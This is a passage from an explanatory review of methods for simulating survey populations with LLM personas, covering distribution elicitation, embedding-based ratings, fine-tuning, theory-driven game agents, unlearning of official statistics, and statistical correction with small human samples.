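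In Grief-Albert and colleagues' tests, the chat models generally gave better estimates than the base models, although the smallest chat and base models were almost tied. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the best estimates of all.

The number of requests this method needs doesn't grow with the population. But it returns only percentages, so researchers can't study a simulated person's other beliefs or later reactions. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) assigns answers from such a distribution to simulated people, but does not claim to predict real individuals.

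Another approach is to ask the model for a separate distribution of answers for each persona and draw one answer from it. When Ziaei did this with GPT-4o, the disagreement ratio rose from 0.61 to 1.34, so the panel now disagreed more than people do. On the importance of family, where people nearly all agree, the panel's answers had twice the human spread. Accuracy fell from 51% to 40%. Widening the spread usually lowers accuracy somewhat, but the excess spread is a more serious fault.

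Nobody tuned these models on the test questions, but their training text may have included the results. The Pew answers in Grief-Albert and colleagues' study date from 2019, and the models' training text runs to 2024 or later. A model's accuracy on an old poll is therefore weak evidence that it can estimate a future one.

### Reading ratings from free text

Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, argue that models give a narrow range of ratings because researchers ask them for numbers. They used 57 surveys of personal care products, with 9,300 human responses on a five-point scale. Two authors work for Colgate-Palmolive and the others for PyMC Labs, a consultancy.

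When asked for a number, personas mostly answered 3, while people mostly answered 4 or 5. So the researchers had each persona write a short statement about whether it would buy the product. A second model converted the statement into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared it with reference statements for each rating. A statement close to the references for 4 and 5 counted partly as a 4 and partly as a 5.

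For GPT-4o, similarity to the human distribution rose from 0.26 to 0.88. This score is 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, so 1 is a perfect match. The ranking of products also improved, with its correlation with the human data rising from 80% to 90% of the highest value that noise in that data allows.

Some of this spread comes from converting each statement into a range of ratings, so the panel would appear to disagree even if every persona wrote the same sentence.

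A result from Maier and colleagues supports this concern. When they removed all demographic details from the prompts for Gemini 2.0 Flash, leaving no assigned differences between panel members, the distribution became more realistic, and the similarity score rose from 0.80 to 0.91. But the panel became much worse at ranking products, reaching only 50% of the possible correlation instead of 92%.

The method needs no training on human answers. It also worked fairly well on a second question, about how relevant the product was, though that test used new reference statements and the same participants. Nearly all the products had average ratings close to 4, so the surveys provide little evidence about topics that divide people, such as politics or inflation.

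### Training on human answers

A more expensive remedy is to train the model on people's responses. The best-known example is Centaur, a Llama model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Other models are trained on survey responses. Ziaei reports that Kolluri and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 social-science experiments. On studies outside the training data, their best model's predictions were 26% closer to the human distributions than before training. Choi and colleagues cite Cao and colleagues, who trained models on each country's distribution of answers and found that the benefits carried over to new questions and countries.

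A training goal that improves accuracy can still reduce disagreement. Ziaei trained the preference-trained model from the table to favour each respondent's own answer over a different answer from someone else. On six new questions, accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, but the disagreement ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50.

Ziaei also trained a smaller model with a reward meant to reproduce the distribution of human answers. Each answer earned points according to how common it was among people. If 60% of people say yes and 40% say no, "yes" earns 1 point and "no" earns 0.67, so the model scores highest by always saying yes. The disagreement ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21. Rewarding a group of answers based on whether their mix matches the human one would avoid this incentive.

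Fine-tuning can work with little data. Choi and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on data from 74 of their 1,466 respondents and tested it on the rest. For each person, they subtracted the average rating of false claims from the average rating of true ones. The table compares the scores produced by some of the methods with people's actual scores.

| Method | Distance from the human distribution | Correlation with the matching person |
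|---|---|---|
| All claims in one prompt | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| One claim per prompt | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| All claims, with five people's answers as examples | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned to write its answer | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuned to choose a category | 0.17 | 0.37 |

The two fine-tuned versions learned from the same 74 people, but one was among the worst methods and the other was the best. The best one uses a small added network that assigns a probability to every rating.

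Both studies tested the models on people or questions that weren't in the training data but came from the same surveys and period, so they don't show whether a trained model would reproduce a later change in opinion. Choi and colleagues also found that accuracy varied between demographic groups.

### Choosing personas by theory

Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, put more effort into testing personas in new situations. They wrote instructions based on theories of behaviour and used human data from a few "seed" games to build a population of agents. Their approach extends the mixture of selfish, fair and efficient agents that Horton and colleagues fitted to sharing games. They aimed to find instructions that describe why people choose differently, so that the same agents can be used in another game.

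Manning and Horton then generated 883,320 new games and had people play a random 1,500 of them. They registered their experiments in advance. On average, the agents predicted people's first moves better than three alternatives: the same AI model without the instructions, the standard equilibrium predictions of game theory, and a model in which people differ in how many steps ahead they reason. In a small separate set of new games, the agents also predicted a new sample of people better than the most relevant published human data did.

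This is a much stronger test than fitting a known distribution because it uses new games and new players. The games had never been played, so the model could not have memorised the results. However, the method needs a suitable theory and human data from related games, and a household's inflation forecast has no obvious equivalent of a seed game. Predicting how a population plays also doesn't show that any particular agent represents a particular person.

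### Making a model forget

If personas agree because the model knows the official figures, removing that knowledge might make their answers more varied. The Towards Data Science article by Ami Dalloul's co-author describes two ways to remove it from Llama 3.1 8B. Gradient ascent adjusts the model to make it worse at predicting inflation statistics and published survey averages. Negative preference optimisation treats those figures as responses to avoid.

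Before this training, 92% of the simulated answers were identical to the most common one, and none was more than 3 percentage points away from it. In the New York Fed's 2020 survey, 44% of people's answers were more than 3 points away from the most common one. Both methods raised the model's share to 43%.

The repair is less complete than it looks. After gradient ascent, personas with a college education and high incomes had the highest inflation expectations, the opposite of the human pattern. The training also included individual survey data, intended to preserve the model's other abilities, so some of the new spread may come from learning how people answer rather than from forgetting the statistics. Running the same training without the forgetting step would separate the two effects.

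The researchers also repeated an earlier experiment in which people received information about inflation. The original model and the one trained by negative preference optimisation revised their forecasts by the same amount whatever they were told. Only gradient ascent produced reactions that varied with the information. In one group, which made up 80% of its personas, news about past inflation and monetary policy lowered expectations by roughly as much as it did among people.

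So two models with the same share of distant answers behaved quite differently when given news. The experiment is a useful test beyond the original survey, but still concerns US inflation. A researcher also needs access to the model's weights, and would presumably have to repeat the process for every topic with well-known statistics.

### Correcting with a small human sample

Statistical correction estimates the model's error without changing the model. Suppose a panel of 2,000 personas expects average inflation of 3.0%. A researcher surveys 100 randomly chosen people from the same population, who expect 4.1% on average. The personas of those 100 people expect 3.2% on average, which is 0.9 points too low. Adding 0.9 points to the full panel's average gives a corrected estimate of 3.9%.

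This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference. A more general version is

corrected mean = human sample mean + λ × (full panel mean − mean of matched personas).

With λ = 1, the result is again 4.1 + (3.0 − 3.2) = 3.9%. With λ = 0, the researcher ignores the personas and uses the human average, 4.1%. The best λ depends on how closely the personas' answers track those of the people they represent. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) explains that the model's bias cancels out because the matched personas and the full panel have the same expected average.

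The personas improve the estimate more when their answers correlate more strongly with people's. With a very large panel and the best λ, a correlation of r reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction r². At r = 0.2, about the figure for Peng and colleagues' digital twins, 100 people plus the panel give an estimate as precise as one from about 104 people alone. At r = 0.5, the equivalent is 133 people.

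In Choi and colleagues' study, correction improved estimates from the most biased personas but sometimes made good estimates worse. For false claims, where the human value was 2.04, it moved the worst estimate from 1.77 to 2.12 and an already close one from 2.02 to 2.11. The corrected estimates from prompted personas were all nearly the same, which suggests that they depended mostly on data from the 74 people in the human sample.

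*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) found larger benefits on three surveys that followed people over time. Correction reduced the bias to below 5%, and the corrected estimates were more precise than the human data alone. With 1,000 human responses, the best balance came from using 60% to 80% of them for correction and the rest for fine-tuning. The two sets must be separate, because a model that has memorised someone's answer will appear to make no error on it.

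The correction applies only to the population, question and date of the human sample. If opinion later shifts, the measured error may no longer be the right one to subtract. Because each question needs its own human sample, a researcher with many questions has to decide how to divide a limited number of respondents among them. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) addresses this problem.

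Correcting a mean also leaves the spread unchanged. If the researcher in the example adds 0.9 points to every persona's forecast, the forecasts remain as far apart as before.

The same method can estimate other features of the distribution, because a percentage is also a mean. If 30% of the 100 people expect inflation above 5%, but only 2% of their personas do, the researcher can add 28 percentage points to the full panel's figure. Repeating this for other thresholds gives a more realistic distribution. But the correction doesn't identify which personas should expect high inflation, so the researcher can't use the corrected percentages to simulate how those people would react to news.
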